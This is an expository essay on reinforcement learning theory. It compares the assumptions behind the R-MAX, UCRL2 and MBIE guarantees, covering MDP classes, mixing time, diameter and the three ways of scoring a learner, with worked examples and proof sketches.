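# The assumptions behind the R-MAX, UCRL2 and MBIE guarantees, and what they mean for extending the results

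## Classes of Markov decision process and three ways to score a learner

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. After each action, the agent observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and it aims for a large total. Because it does not know at first how its environment works, it must choose at every step between the action that looks best so far and a less familiar one that may turn out better. Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent moves among a set of states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

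Until the late 1990s, results for general MDPs were asymptotic. They showed that a learner would eventually behave optimally, but gave no bound on the number of steps this would take. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gave such a bound for the algorithm E3. Three later algorithms have become standard reference points, and all three are optimistic, meaning that the agent plans as if poorly known actions were as good as the data allow. R-MAX, from *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), assumes that any action not yet tried often enough gives the largest possible reward. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) studies model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which puts confidence intervals around the agent's estimates and plans with the most favourable values inside them. UCRL2,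 from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), uses confidence intervals in a similar way to maximise long-run average reward.

The UCRL2 guarantee assumes a communicating MDP. Strehl and Littman's theorem for MBIE holds in every finite MDP, communicating or not, and in their work on R-MAX, Brafman and Tennenholtz state that they do not restrict themselves to the ergodic case. A popular summary is therefore wrong to say that R-MAX assumes an ergodic MDP and MBIE a non-communicating one. The three guarantees also score the learner in three different ways, which accounts for much of the apparent difference between the algorithms.

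### Policies, gain, bias and discounted value

A finite MDP has finite sets of states and actions. An agent that takes action a in state s receives a reward with mean r(s, a) and moves to state s' with probability p(s' | s, a). Rewards here lie between 0 and 1; rescaling brings any bounded reward into that range.

A two-state example, the stay-or-move MDP, illustrates most of the definitions. In each state, A or B, the agent can stay or move to the other state. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and every other choice gives 0.

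A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The rule a learner follows may depend on everything that has happened so far, and for a learner it has to. A stationary policy depends on the current state alone, so it turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain, a process that hops between states with fixed probabilities. The gain of a policy pi is its long-run average reward per step from a starting state s:

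    rho(pi, s) = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) E[ r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T ]

The optimal gain rho*(s) is the largest gain any policy achieves from s, and in a finite MDP some stationary policy achieves it. When the optimal gain is the same from every state, we write it as rho*. In the stay-or-move MDP, rho* = 1, which a policy achieves by going to B and staying there.

Gain is blind to anything that happens only finitely often. An agent that starts in A loses one step's reward on the way to B, and the average forgets it. The bias h(s) records this kind of lasting advantage or disadvantage in total reward. When the optimal gain does not depend on the state, gain and bias together satisfy the optimality equation

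    rho* + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + sum over s' of p(s' | s, a) h(s') ]

In the example, h(B) = 0 and h(A) = -1 solve it. An agent that starts in A falls one unit of reward behind an agent that starts in B and never catches up. The span of the bias is its largest value minus its smallest, here 1. A large span means that an agent can lose a lot of reward by being in the wrong state, even when it can recover.

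The other common way to add up an endless stream of rewards is to discount it. With a discount factor gamma, at least 0 and below 1, the discounted value of a policy is

    V(pi, s) = E[ r_1 + gamma r_2 + gamma^2 r_3 + ... ]

and V*(s) is the largest value any policy achieves from s. No value can exceed 1/(1 - gamma). (Conventions differ. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, multiply the whole sum by 1 - gamma, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.) With gamma = 0.9 the best value in the stay-or-move MDP is 10 from B and 9 from A.

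The discounted value of a stationary policy equals its gain divided by 1 - gamma, plus its bias, plus a remainder that vanishes as gamma approaches 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) sets out this expansion, which goes back to David Blackwell in 1962. In the example, the remainder is zero for the optimal policy, so its discounted value is exactly 10 + 0 = 10 from B and 10 - 1 = 9 from A.

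### Five classes of MDP

A stationary policy produces a Markov chain on the MDP's states. A state is recurrent if the chain, started there, returns with probability 1, in which case it returns infinitely often. A state is transient if the probability of return is below 1, in which case the chain visits it only finitely many times. A recurrent class is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the chain never leaves once it enters. Every finite chain has at least one. Whether a state is recurrent depends on the policy. In the stay-or-move MDP, A is recurrent under the policy "stay everywhere" and transient under the policy "move from A, stay in B".

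The classes of MDP differ in what they require of these chains. In *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) emphasise whether a definition's condition must hold for *every* policy or only for *some* policy.

An MDP is ergodic if, under every stationary policy, the chain reaches every state from every other state. For example, an MDP with two states is ergodic if it has two actions, "hold", which switches state with probability 0.1, and "jump", which switches with probability 0.5. The agent keeps visiting both states whatever it does.

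An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. The policy may differ from pair to pair. The stay-or-move MDP is communicating because the agent can always move. It is not ergodic because the agent can also stay, so the agent must choose to explore.

An MDP is weakly communicating if it has one communicating set of states that no action leads out of, and all its other states are transient under every policy. For example, the stay-or-move pair becomes a weakly communicating MDP if we add a start state from which every action leads to A, with no way back. The agent sees the start state only once, so that visit doesn't affect its long-run average reward. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits the communicating class to Bather in 1973 and the weakly communicating class to Platzman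 in 1977.

A general MDP comes with no structural assumption. The simplest example outside the weakly communicating class has a start state with two one-way doors, each leading to a room that the agent can never leave. Each room is a recurrent class, and the rooms may give different average rewards, so the optimal gain can depend on the agent's state. Yu and Heidt (2026) write in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that the agent can always undo a mistake in a weakly communicating MDP, but that outside this class a policy may commit the process to a worse regime permanently, as when a robot goes down a slope too steep for it to climb. A trap is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and whose best gain is below what was available before the agent entered.

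An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. Ergodic MDPs are unichain, because their one recurrent class contains every state. The stay-or-move MDP is not, because the policy "stay everywhere" has two recurrent classes, {A} and {B}. Arora and colleagues observe that two such self-loops on distinct states are enough to break the condition. They also give a test for MDPs with deterministic moves, which are unichain exactly when any two cycles in the graph share a state. If two deterministic unichain MDPs are joined by a path in each direction, the result is usually not unichain, though it is weakly communicating.

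Every unichain MDP is weakly communicating. If the agent chooses all actions with equal probability, its policy has one recurrent class, C. No action leads out of C, and the states in C can all reach one another. If some other policy made a state outside C recurrent, the recurrent class around that state could not overlap C, because no path leads out of C. The agent could then follow that policy in the new class and any policy inside C. This would be a single stationary policy with two recurrent classes, so the MDP would not be unichain. Every state outside C is therefore transient under every policy.

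The unichain and communicating classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Removing the option of staying in B, so that the agent must return to A, makes the stay-or-move MDP unichain while keeping it communicating. It is still not ergodic, since an agent that stays in A never reaches B. The table lists this variant with the other examples and includes the diameter, which measures how long the agent needs to travel between states.

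| MDP | Ergodic | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold or jump | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Stay or move in A, forced return from B | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Stay or move in both states | no | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Start state, then hold or jump | no | yes | no | yes | infinite |
| Start state, then stay or move | no | no | no | yes | infinite |
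| Two one-way doors | no | no | no | no | infinite |

Papers define terms such as *ergodic* differently, which causes some of the confusion about assumptions. The word often carries an extra condition. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) and *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026), the chain under every policy must also be aperiodic, meaning that returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. An MDP with two states and a single action that always switches between them fails this condition. It is still ergodic in the sense used here, which is also the sense in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) and *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012). Kearns and Singh apply the word to a policy instead, and call an MDP unichain when all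 its policies are ergodic. They add that this does not imply that every policy visits every state. Brafman and Tennenholtz nonetheless equate Kearns and Singh's ergodicity with the stronger property that every state reaches every other.

*Multichain* also has two meanings, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out. Strictly, it describes an MDP in which some policy has two or more recurrent classes, so the stay-or-move MDP is multichain. Loosely, it means a general MDP. An MDP is *non-communicating* if some state cannot reach some other state under any policy. The summary of MBIE misuses this term to describe a theorem that makes no assumption, rather than an MDP.

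In a weakly communicating MDP, the optimal gain does not depend on the starting state, because the agent always ends up in the single communicating set and can reach the best part of it from there. In a general MDP, the optimal gain can vary by state. Yu and Heidt give an equation for it alongside the one for the bias, in which rho*(s) is the largest expected value of rho*(s') that any action in s can produce. This equation is trivial in a communicating MDP, where rho* is constant, but in the two-door example it determines which door the agent should choose.

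### How long it takes: diameter and mixing time

Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter as a measure of how well connected an MDP is. It is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, when the agent uses the fastest policy for that pair:

    D = max over pairs s, s' of ( min over policies pi of E[ steps pi needs to get from s to s' ] )

In the hold-or-jump MDP, the agent switches states by jumping, which takes two steps on average. A finite MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating. The diameter can be arbitrarily large, but Jaksch and colleagues show that it is at least log_A(S) − 3, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With a million states and two actions, the diameter is at least 16.9.

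The added start state shows that the diameter can overstate the difficulty of a problem. The diameter is infinite there only because it accounts for a journey that no sensible agent would want to make. The span is less prone to this. Bartlett and Tewari prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most the expected time the agent needs to get from its worst-placed state to the state with the highest bias, which in turn is at most the diameter. The first bound holds because the agent can always travel to the better state, forgoing at most the optimal gain at each step.

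Their example makes the gap concrete. In state 1 the agent receives 0.9 a step and leaves for state 2 with probability 0.01; in state 2 it receives 1 forever. The span is 10, the expected travel time to state 2 is 100, and the diameter is infinite. (The printed version also gives the agent an action that stays in state 1 forever. With that action state 1 is no longer transient under every policy, so the MDP is not weakly communicating, although the optimal gain is still 1 from both states. Without it the numbers are the same and the example does its job.)

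The analysis of R-MAX uses a different clock, which Kearns and Singh devised for E3. They start from the observation that a policy may have an excellent gain and still take a very long time to show it. Suppose that an agent in state 0 receives nothing and crosses to state 1 with probability 0.01 at each step, and that state 1 pays 1 forever. The gain is 1 from both states. But the expected crossing takes 100 steps, and the average reward from state 0 does not climb above 0.9 until step 1,000. No learner can fairly be expected to do in fifty steps what the best policy does in a thousand. Write U(s, pi, t) for the expected average reward of policy pi over its first t steps from s, and U(pi) for the lowest gain that pi has from any starting state. The epsilon-return mixing time, in Brafman and Tennenholtz's version, is

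    T_eps(pi) = smallest T such that U(s, pi, t) > U(pi) - epsilon for every state s and every t >= T

(They work with two-player games. An MDP is the special case where the opponent has no choices, so the formula leaves the opponent out.) The diameter depends only on the MDP's transitions, whereas the mixing time belongs to a policy and also depends on the rewards and on epsilon. Jaksch and colleagues remark that it is easy to build MDPs of diameter D in which the optimal policy has a mixing time of about D/epsilon, as in the example above, where 100/0.1 gives a thousand steps.

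This mixing time is a weaker notion than the usual one in probability theory, because it requires only the average reward to settle, not the whole distribution over states. Much current work on average reward, including the paper by Jiao and colleagues, uses "mixing time" for a bound on how fast the chain settles under every policy, which amounts to assuming a strong form of ergodicity.

### Three ways to score a learner

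Each of the three algorithms has a theorem guaranteeing that, with high probability, the learner performs nearly as well as a given standard, but the standard differs between the theorems.

R-MAX is scored by average reward, and its benchmark is the highest U(pi) among policies whose epsilon-return mixing time is at most T. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the learner's average reward comes within 2 epsilon of this benchmark in a number of steps polynomial in T, the size of the MDP and the accuracy parameters. U(pi) takes the minimum over starting states. They anticipate the objection that this makes the task too easy, and call it "the only reasonable choice". A learner cannot know that an action leads to a much worse state until it has tried it, so it cannot guarantee the value of the state it started in.

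MBIE's guarantee concerns discounted value, and the score is a count of bad steps. At each step t the learner, with everything it has seen so far, amounts to a policy A_t for the future. The sample complexity of exploration, a definition Strehl and Littman take from Sham Kakade, is

    N(epsilon) = number of steps t at which V(A_t, s_t) < V*(s_t) - epsilon

where s_t is the state the learner is in at that moment. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in MDPs) if, with probability at least 1 - delta, this number stays below a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/epsilon, 1/delta and 1/(1 - gamma). Strehl and Littman's formal definition adds that the computation per step must be polynomial too. The bad steps may come at any time. They have to be allowed to, because it can take arbitrarily long before the learner first sets foot in some region, and it will need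 to make its mistakes there when it does.

UCRL2's guarantee bounds the regret, the reward that the learner has missed after T steps:

    Regret(T) = T rho* - ( r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T )

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward approaches the optimum. Comparing against T times rho* is fair when the diameter D is finite because, as Jaksch and colleagues note, even an agent that knew the MDP could beat it in expectation only by an amount of order D. One could instead compare the learner with the reward an optimal policy actually collects under the same random outcomes. Sayedana and colleagues prove that the two versions differ by at most about the square root of T, so a bound of that order for one carries over to the other.

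### The two doors

The differences are clearest in an MDP with two one-way doors. The start state gives a reward of 0. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a room that gives 0.1 at every step. The agent's actions inside a room have no effect. Suppose a learner with no prior knowledge picks the door to the 0.1 room.

The learner meets R-MAX's standard. The minimum over starting states includes the poor room, where every policy earns 0.1, so U(pi) = 0.1 for every policy. The learner collects 0.1 a step, and its average is within 0.01 of the benchmark from step 11 on. The same would be true of any learner, which is the weakness of this score. A single dead-end state that gives no reward lowers the benchmark to 0, and the theorem is then true but uninformative. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge this, saying that their results are primarily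 interesting in the ergodic case, where the optimal gain is the same from every starting state.

With gamma = 0.9, the discounted count is one. At the start the best available value is 9 (nothing now, then 0.9 times 10), and the learner's policy has a value of 0.9, so that step is bad for any epsilon below 8.1. One step later the learner is in the poor room, where it obtains the best possible value, 1, so it never takes another bad step. A learner that tosses a coin has one bad step even if the coin comes up right, because the count depends on the value of its policy at the start, which is 4.95 however the coin lands. Strehl and Littman discuss nearly the same case, where the first action leads to one of two separate sets of states, one rich and one poor. They explain that Fiechter had earlier avoided penalising an unlucky first choice by letting the learner return to the start for each new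 trial. Counting from the current state achieves something similar without a reset.

The count also has a weakness, since it records how often the learner errs but not how much reward each error loses. It also depends heavily on gamma. Jaksch and colleagues illustrate this with the extreme case gamma = 0, where only the immediate reward matters. In the stay-or-move MDP, both actions in A give reward 0, so an agent that stays in A forever takes no bad steps, while its regret grows by 1 at every step. This happens even though the MDP is communicating, so the agent can still reach every state.

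The learner scores worst on regret. The optimal gain from the start state is 1, the learner's gain is 0.1, and its regret after T steps is 0.9T + 0.1, or 900.1 after a thousand steps. Its regret keeps growing even though it acts optimally from its second step onwards.

No algorithm can reliably pick the good door. Take a second version of the MDP with the doors swapped. The learner makes its only relevant choice before it has seen anything, so it must choose the left door with the same probability q in both versions. In the long run, its expected regret grows by 0.9(1 - q) a step if the left door is the good one and by 0.9q if the right door is. The two rates add up to 0.9, so at least one of them is 0.45 or more. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove the same for rooms with rewards of 1 and 0, where the loss is at least one half a step. They attribute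 this loss to the learner visiting the start state only once. They also show that a single policy can keep its expected regret growing more slowly than T in every weakly communicating MDP.

Whether the learner in the poor room scores well depends on the state from which the comparison begins, not on discounting. Kearns and Singh consider scoring a learner on undiscounted average reward, but only from the state it has reached. The wrong-door learner passes that test as well, because 0.1 is the best gain available in the poor room. If discounted values are compared from the *start* state, however, the learner obtains 0.9 against 9 and cannot make up the difference later. Regret compares the learner with the best it could have done from the start state, the PAC-MDP count compares it with the best it can do from its current state, and R-MAX's benchmark is the best that can be achieved from the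 worst state.

The assumptions a theorem needs depend on what the learner is compared with. Kearns and Singh's paper shows this most clearly, because it treats discounted and undiscounted reward with closely related algorithms. Their discounted result, which requires a near-optimal policy from the current state, extends to arbitrary MDPs unchanged. Their undiscounted result, which they first prove for unichain MDPs, extends only after they lower the benchmark to the worst starting state, or require only good prospects from the state the learner has reached. Bartlett and Tewari say that no regret guarantee is possible in general MDPs "unless we modify our criterion", so they assume weak communication.

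The same holds for individual algorithms. Kakade showed that R-MAX, whose original analysis concerns average reward, is also PAC-MDP in the discounted setting. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) analyses a UCRL-style algorithm by counting bad steps. Its upper bound assumes that each action has at most two possible next states, which is unrelated to whether the agent can return to a state it has left. The same algorithm may therefore need an assumption such as "communicating" under one criterion but not under another.

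## R-MAX: mixing time and the role of ergodicity

Brafman and Tennenholtz's average-reward analysis of R-MAX assumes that the agent receives a mixing time as input. The discounted analysis, by Kakade (2003) and later Strehl, Li and Littman (*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, 2009), needs neither a mixing time nor any condition on the MDP. Both analyses build on Kearns and Singh's E3.

### From E3 to R-MAX

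E3 stands for Explicit Explore or Exploit. The agent records what happens each time it tries an action in a state. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there often enough for its estimates to be reliable. In an unknown state the agent takes the action it has tried least, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. In a known state it plans T steps ahead, using a partial model in which a single extra state, which the agent cannot leave, replaces all the unknown states. It computes one plan that maximises reward, where the extra state gives no reward, and another that maximises the chance of reaching the extra state. If the first plan is close enough to optimal, the agent follows it for T steps, and otherwise it follows the second.

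Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted an algorithm that would also work against an opponent, so they state R-MAX for two-player, fixed-sum stochastic games. In these games, both players choose an action in each state, their choices together determine the rewards and the next-state probabilities, and the players' rewards add up to a constant. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one action. When the opponent has more than one, E3's explicit choice between exploring and exploiting breaks down, because the opponent influences which states come next and may be able to block a plan to explore. R-MAX therefore has only one plan. It keeps E3's extra state in the model but gives it the largest possible reward instead of zero, so a plan that maximises reward leads the agent to explore where the model predicts that exploring will increase its reward.

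For an MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Build a model with the S real states and a fictitious state G0. In the model every action in every state pays 1 and leads to G0, and the agent stays in G0 for ever. Every state-action pair starts as unknown.
2. From the current state, compute the policy with the highest expected reward over the next T steps in the model.
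3. Follow it for T steps, or until a new pair becomes known.
4. When trying a pair for the first time, record its reward. (In this setting the same pair always pays the same reward, so one observation is enough.) Record the next state each time, until the pair is known.
5. When a pair has K1 recorded next states, mark it as known and replace its transition to G0 with the observed frequencies. Then return to step 2.

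The threshold, with delta the failure probability that the user allows, is

    K1 = max( (4 S T / epsilon)^3 , 6 ln^3(6 S A / delta) ) + 1

(The tail bound in the proof calls for 8 where the formula has 6, a harmless slip because the first term is almost always the larger.)

In the stay-or-move MDP, the policy that moves from A and stays in B averages (t - 1)/t over its first t steps from A. That average first exceeds 0.9 at t = 11, so the mixing time for epsilon = 0.1 is 11. K1 is then about 880 cubed, or 681 million trials for each of the four state-action pairs. A standard tail bound would reduce this to about 600,000 for the same accuracy. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubt that a bound polynomial in the number of states and the mixing time will be a useful guarantee in practice, since both are likely to be large in real environments.

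### The proof

The simulation lemma concerns two MDPs with the same states and rewards whose transition probabilities differ by at most epsilon/(ST). For every policy and starting state, the expected average rewards over T steps in the two MDPs differ by at most epsilon. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this by considering a process that follows the approximate MDP for i steps and the true one after that. Raising i by one changes a single transition, in which S probabilities are each off by at most epsilon/(ST), so the probabilities of all T-step paths change by at most epsilon/T in total. Over all T changes, the total is at most epsilon. Since no path has an average reward above 1, the expected average reward also changes by at most epsilon.

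Kearns and Singh's earlier version of the lemma requires accuracy on the order of (epsilon/(ST)) squared, so their threshold grows with the fourth power of ST/epsilon, compared with the third power in R-MAX.

The explore-or-exploit lemma explains why one optimistic plan is enough. Suppose for the moment that the estimates for the known pairs are exactly right. Call the true MDP M and the agent's optimistic version M_L. A path that avoids unknown pairs has the same probability and the same reward in both. On any other path the average rewards differ by at most 1. No policy earns less in M_L than in M, because unknown pairs pay the maximum there. Writing P for the probability that the agent tries an unknown pair within the next T steps, we get

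    (agent's T-step average in M) >= (its T-step average in M_L) - P
                                  >= (best T-step average in M) - P

For any alpha, either the agent is within alpha of the best T-step plan, or it has at least an alpha chance of trying an unknown pair. The agent doesn't need to know which is true. In a game, an opponent can stop the agent from learning only by keeping it among known pairs, where the model is right and the agent receives the value it planned for.

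Some state-action pairs may never become known. Suppose the agent in the stay-or-move MDP has learned every pair except "move in B". Staying in B gives a reward of 1 per step, and the model's estimate for moving is no higher. The agent can therefore stay in B indefinitely without learning what moving does, and its policy is optimal. If staying in B gave a reward of 0.9, the agent would try moving K1 times before settling on a policy.

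The agent can try unknown pairs at most SA K1 times, since after that every pair is known. With alpha set to epsilon/2, each exploring phase has at least an epsilon/2 chance of using up one of these tries, so with high probability the number of exploring phases is of order SA K1/epsilon. The agent may earn nothing in these phases, so it needs about 1/epsilon times as many good phases to bring its average back up. Multiplying the factors gives a total of order S^4 A T^4 / epsilon^5 steps, up to logarithms. The corresponding figure for E3, with the number of actions held fixed, is S^5 T^5 / epsilon^6.

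The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 - delta, R-MAX attains an expected return of at least

    Opt(Pi(epsilon, T)) - 2 epsilon

within a number of steps polynomial in S, A, T, 1/epsilon and 1/delta. Here Pi(epsilon, T) is the set of policies that mix within T steps, and Opt is the benchmark from the previous section. Brafman and Tennenholtz allot half an epsilon each to the explore-or-exploit lemma, to errors in the model and to bad luck, which leaves half an epsilon for the reward missed while exploring.

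The lemmas all concern rewards over T steps, and the mixing time links these to long-run value. A policy pi in Pi(epsilon, T) averages more than U(pi) - epsilon over T steps from any state. An R-MAX agent starts each phase in the state where the previous one ended, and the best T-step plan from there does at least as well as pi. The argument does not require the agent to return to a state it has left.

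### What ergodicity adds

The last inequality holds from every state because U(pi) is a minimum over starting states. Kearns and Singh introduce that minimum only near the end of their paper, after treating the unichain case to avoid cumbersome technical details. Brafman and Tennenholtz use it from the start. They then suggest restricting attention to states from which it is not too hard to reach any other. They link this restriction to Kearns and Singh's assumption and to irreducibility, the corresponding condition for stochastic games, which Hoffman and Karp studied in 1966. The common belief that R-MAX assumes ergodicity probably comes from this passage.

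In an ergodic MDP, the optimal gain is the same from every starting state, so taking the minimum over starting states does not weaken the guarantee. The agent also keeps returning to each state, so it can learn from its mistakes there.

However, a much weaker condition, that the MDP is weakly communicating, is enough to make the benchmark equal to rho*. In any such MDP, a single stationary policy achieves the optimal gain from every state, so its guaranteed value is rho*. The theorem compares the learner with rho* as soon as T reaches that policy's mixing time. For example, the stay-or-move MDP is not ergodic, but with T = 11 and epsilon = 0.1 the theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.8 out of a possible 1.

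Traps weaken the theorem. Suppose we add an action "quit" in A, which leads to a dead end that pays 0 forever, and lower the reward for staying in B to 0.9, while the agent still takes 1 as the largest possible reward. Let T = 20, and suppose the agent has learned every other state-action pair in A and B. If it stays in B for 20 steps, it receives 18. In its model, moving to A yields 0 and quitting then yields 1 in each of the remaining 19 steps, for a total of 19. The agent therefore leaves B, quits, and never gets out of the dead end. The same happens for any T above 10.

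The theorem still holds, because the dead end lowers the benchmark to 0. Optimism makes things worse here, because the agent leaves a good position it has already found to test the one action it should avoid. At the two one-way doors, every learner has to choose without knowing where each door leads, but here a more cautious learner could have stayed in B.

### Guessing the mixing time

R-MAX takes T as an input, but an agent in an unknown MDP will rarely know it. Kearns and Singh remove this input by running the algorithm with T = 1, then T = 2, and so on. If P(T) steps are enough for a given T, the agent reaches the true value T0 after at most T0 times P(T0) steps, which is still polynomial. From then on every guess is large enough, and each run is near-optimal. Brafman and Tennenholtz calculate that a further T0/x runs reduce the early losses, averaged over all steps, to at most x per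 step. The agent can keep its statistics from one run to the next, so it doesn't have to explore from scratch each time.

Because the procedure never stops, the guess eventually becomes exponentially larger than T0, and computing a plan that far ahead takes exponential time. Brafman and Tennenholtz do not consider this serious, because it happens only after exponentially many steps, most of them near-optimal. They add that in an MDP the agent can probably notice at some point that its model is already accurate enough.

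E3 also takes the optimal return as an input, which the agent uses to decide whether its exploiting plan is good enough. The agent can do without this input if it first tests whether exploring has a reasonable chance of success and exploits only when it does not, but it then visits everything within reasonable reach before it exploits anything. R-MAX does not need the optimal return because it never explicitly chooses between exploring and exploiting. It does need the largest possible reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz believe that an agent could start with a guess and raise it whenever it receives a reward at least as large as the guess, but they do not prove this.

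### Discounted R-MAX

Brafman and Tennenholtz explain in their conclusion that they did not treat discounted reward because every learner does badly at first, and under discounting later rewards cannot make up for it. They say they could replicate Kearns and Singh's solution, which judges the agent only on its discounted reward from the state it has reached. Kakade's count of bad steps applies the same idea to an agent that never stops.

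Strehl and colleagues analyse nearly the same algorithm, but their agent computes discounted values instead of T-step averages. It gives each unknown pair the value 1/(1 - gamma), the most that any policy can achieve, or a tighter upper bound if the user supplies one. A pair becomes known after m tries, and the agent ignores later observations of it.

The main change in the proof is that a horizon replaces the mixing time. Rewards more than

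    H = (1/(1 - gamma)) ln( 1/(epsilon (1 - gamma)) )

steps ahead add at most epsilon to any policy's value. With gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, H is about 46. The horizon depends only on the discount factor and the accuracy, so the agent can calculate it before its first step. The mixing time depends on an MDP that the agent has not yet seen.

At each step, the agent has some probability of trying an unknown state-action pair within the next H steps. If this is below epsilon (1 - gamma)/2, the optimistic model is accurate enough along the agent's likely path that its policy is near-optimal from the current state. The proof gives a gap of 4 epsilon, which rescaling reduces to epsilon. Otherwise the policy may not be near-optimal, but the agent has at least that probability of trying an unknown pair within H steps, and this can happen at most SA times m times before every pair is known. A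 coin that lands heads with probability p needs about k/p tosses to produce k heads. The number of steps on which the policy is not near-optimal is therefore, up to logarithms, at most SA m times H/(epsilon (1 - gamma)).

To estimate a whole row of S transition probabilities accurately enough, the agent needs m of order S/(epsilon^2 (1 - gamma)^4). The result is a bound of

    S^2 A / ( epsilon^3 (1 - gamma)^6 )

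bad steps, up to logarithms, in any finite MDP. Strehl and colleagues note that their analysis avoids mixing-time arguments, and that the bound does not depend on quantities such as the mixing time or the diameter, which may be hard to determine in advance. The price is a steep dependence on the discount factor. Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by a million.

Discounting does not keep the agent out of traps. With gamma = 0.95, staying in B in the earlier example is worth 18, while moving to A and quitting is worth 19 in the model, so the agent quits here too. But the score changes. The agent's steps on the way to the dead end count as bad, and then the count stops, as it did in the poor room behind the wrong door, because the agent never again meets the unknown state-action pairs it left behind.

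Some of these proofs nevertheless implicitly assumed a form of ergodicity. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, observed that earlier versions of the lemma on estimated transition probabilities assumed that the agent completes its m tries of a pair. It may not. For example, the agent tries the "quit" action only once. They conclude that the earlier lemmas are correct only if, under every policy, the probability of visiting each state stays above some positive number. They fix the proof by filling in the missing observations with the true probabilities, which is legitimate because this happens only in the analysis and the agent never uses the added observations. Strehl and colleagues handle the related problem of dependent observations in a footnote that refers to the full proof in Strehl and Littman's paper on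 MBIE. The theorem holds without the ergodicity assumption.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) extends the counting argument to rewards that depend on the history, which a finite automaton tracks. Its bound is again the number of tries of unknown components times the horizon, divided by the probability of reaching an unknown component.

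### Discounted exploration bounds in 2026

Strehl and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the number of states, S, because the agent must estimate S^2 A transition probabilities. Szita and Szepesvári removed one factor of S with a variant called MoRmax. The agent collects small, fresh batches of observations for each state-action pair and revises its model only when the pair's value has dropped noticeably. Each batch has to be accurate only for the value functions the agent encounters, and there are only polynomially many of these.

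Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, came closer to the limit. Their agent plans with a weighted mix of estimated reward and its own uncertainty, and the weight on uncertainty falls as data accumulate. They assume no particular structure in the MDP. The table omits logarithmic factors from each bound on the number of bad steps.

| Algorithm and source | Bound | Restriction on the MDP |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX, Strehl and colleagues | S^2 A / (epsilon^3 (1 - gamma)^6) | none |
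| MoRmax, Szita and Szepesvári | S A / (epsilon^2 (1 - gamma)^6) | none |
| UCRL variant, *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* | S A / (epsilon^2 (1 - gamma)^3) | at most two next states per pair |
| EUBRL, Ma and Lee | S A / (epsilon^2 (1 - gamma)^3) + S^2 A / (epsilon (1 - gamma)^2) | none |

The first term of Ma and Lee's bound matches the known lower bound, and it dominates when epsilon is at most 1/(S(1 - gamma)), which is the largest possible value divided by S. For larger epsilon, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. With 100 states, gamma = 0.99 and epsilon = 1, the first term is a hundred million times smaller than the R-MAX bound.

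Guarantees on discounted regret, like those that count bad steps, can hold without structural assumptions. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, study a form of regret that adds up (1 - gamma) V*(s_t) - r_t, where s_t is the state the learner is in. They point out that measuring the learner against the optimal value from the states it visits makes sublinear regret possible without the assumptions that average-reward regret requires. For the learner that picked the wrong door, with gamma = 0.9, this regret stays at 0.9 forever. The best achievable rate is of order sqrt(SAT/(1 - gamma)), where T is now the number of steps, and several algorithms reach it.

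These results concern an agent that has to travel to the states it wants to learn about. Traps do not hinder learning with a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample for any state-action pair on request. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled how many samples that setting requires, up to constant factors, when the learner fixes its requests in advance. The number is of order SA log(SA/delta) / (epsilon^2 (1 - gamma)^3). They describe the sample complexity of exploration as a related but different setting. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers have settled the limits for finite MDPs only very recently, and for several major models but not all.

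## MBIE: a guarantee for every MDP, and why its samples can be treated as independent

MBIE's guarantee, like that of discounted R-MAX, limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy is not near-optimal from its current state. It holds in every finite MDP and matches the R-MAX bound up to logarithmic factors. An R-MAX agent ignores its data on a state-action pair until it has tried the pair m times, whereas an MBIE agent updates its estimates after every try. Strehl and Littman also show why these proofs can use standard statistical bounds even though the agent's observations are not independent.

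### Confidence intervals and the optimistic model

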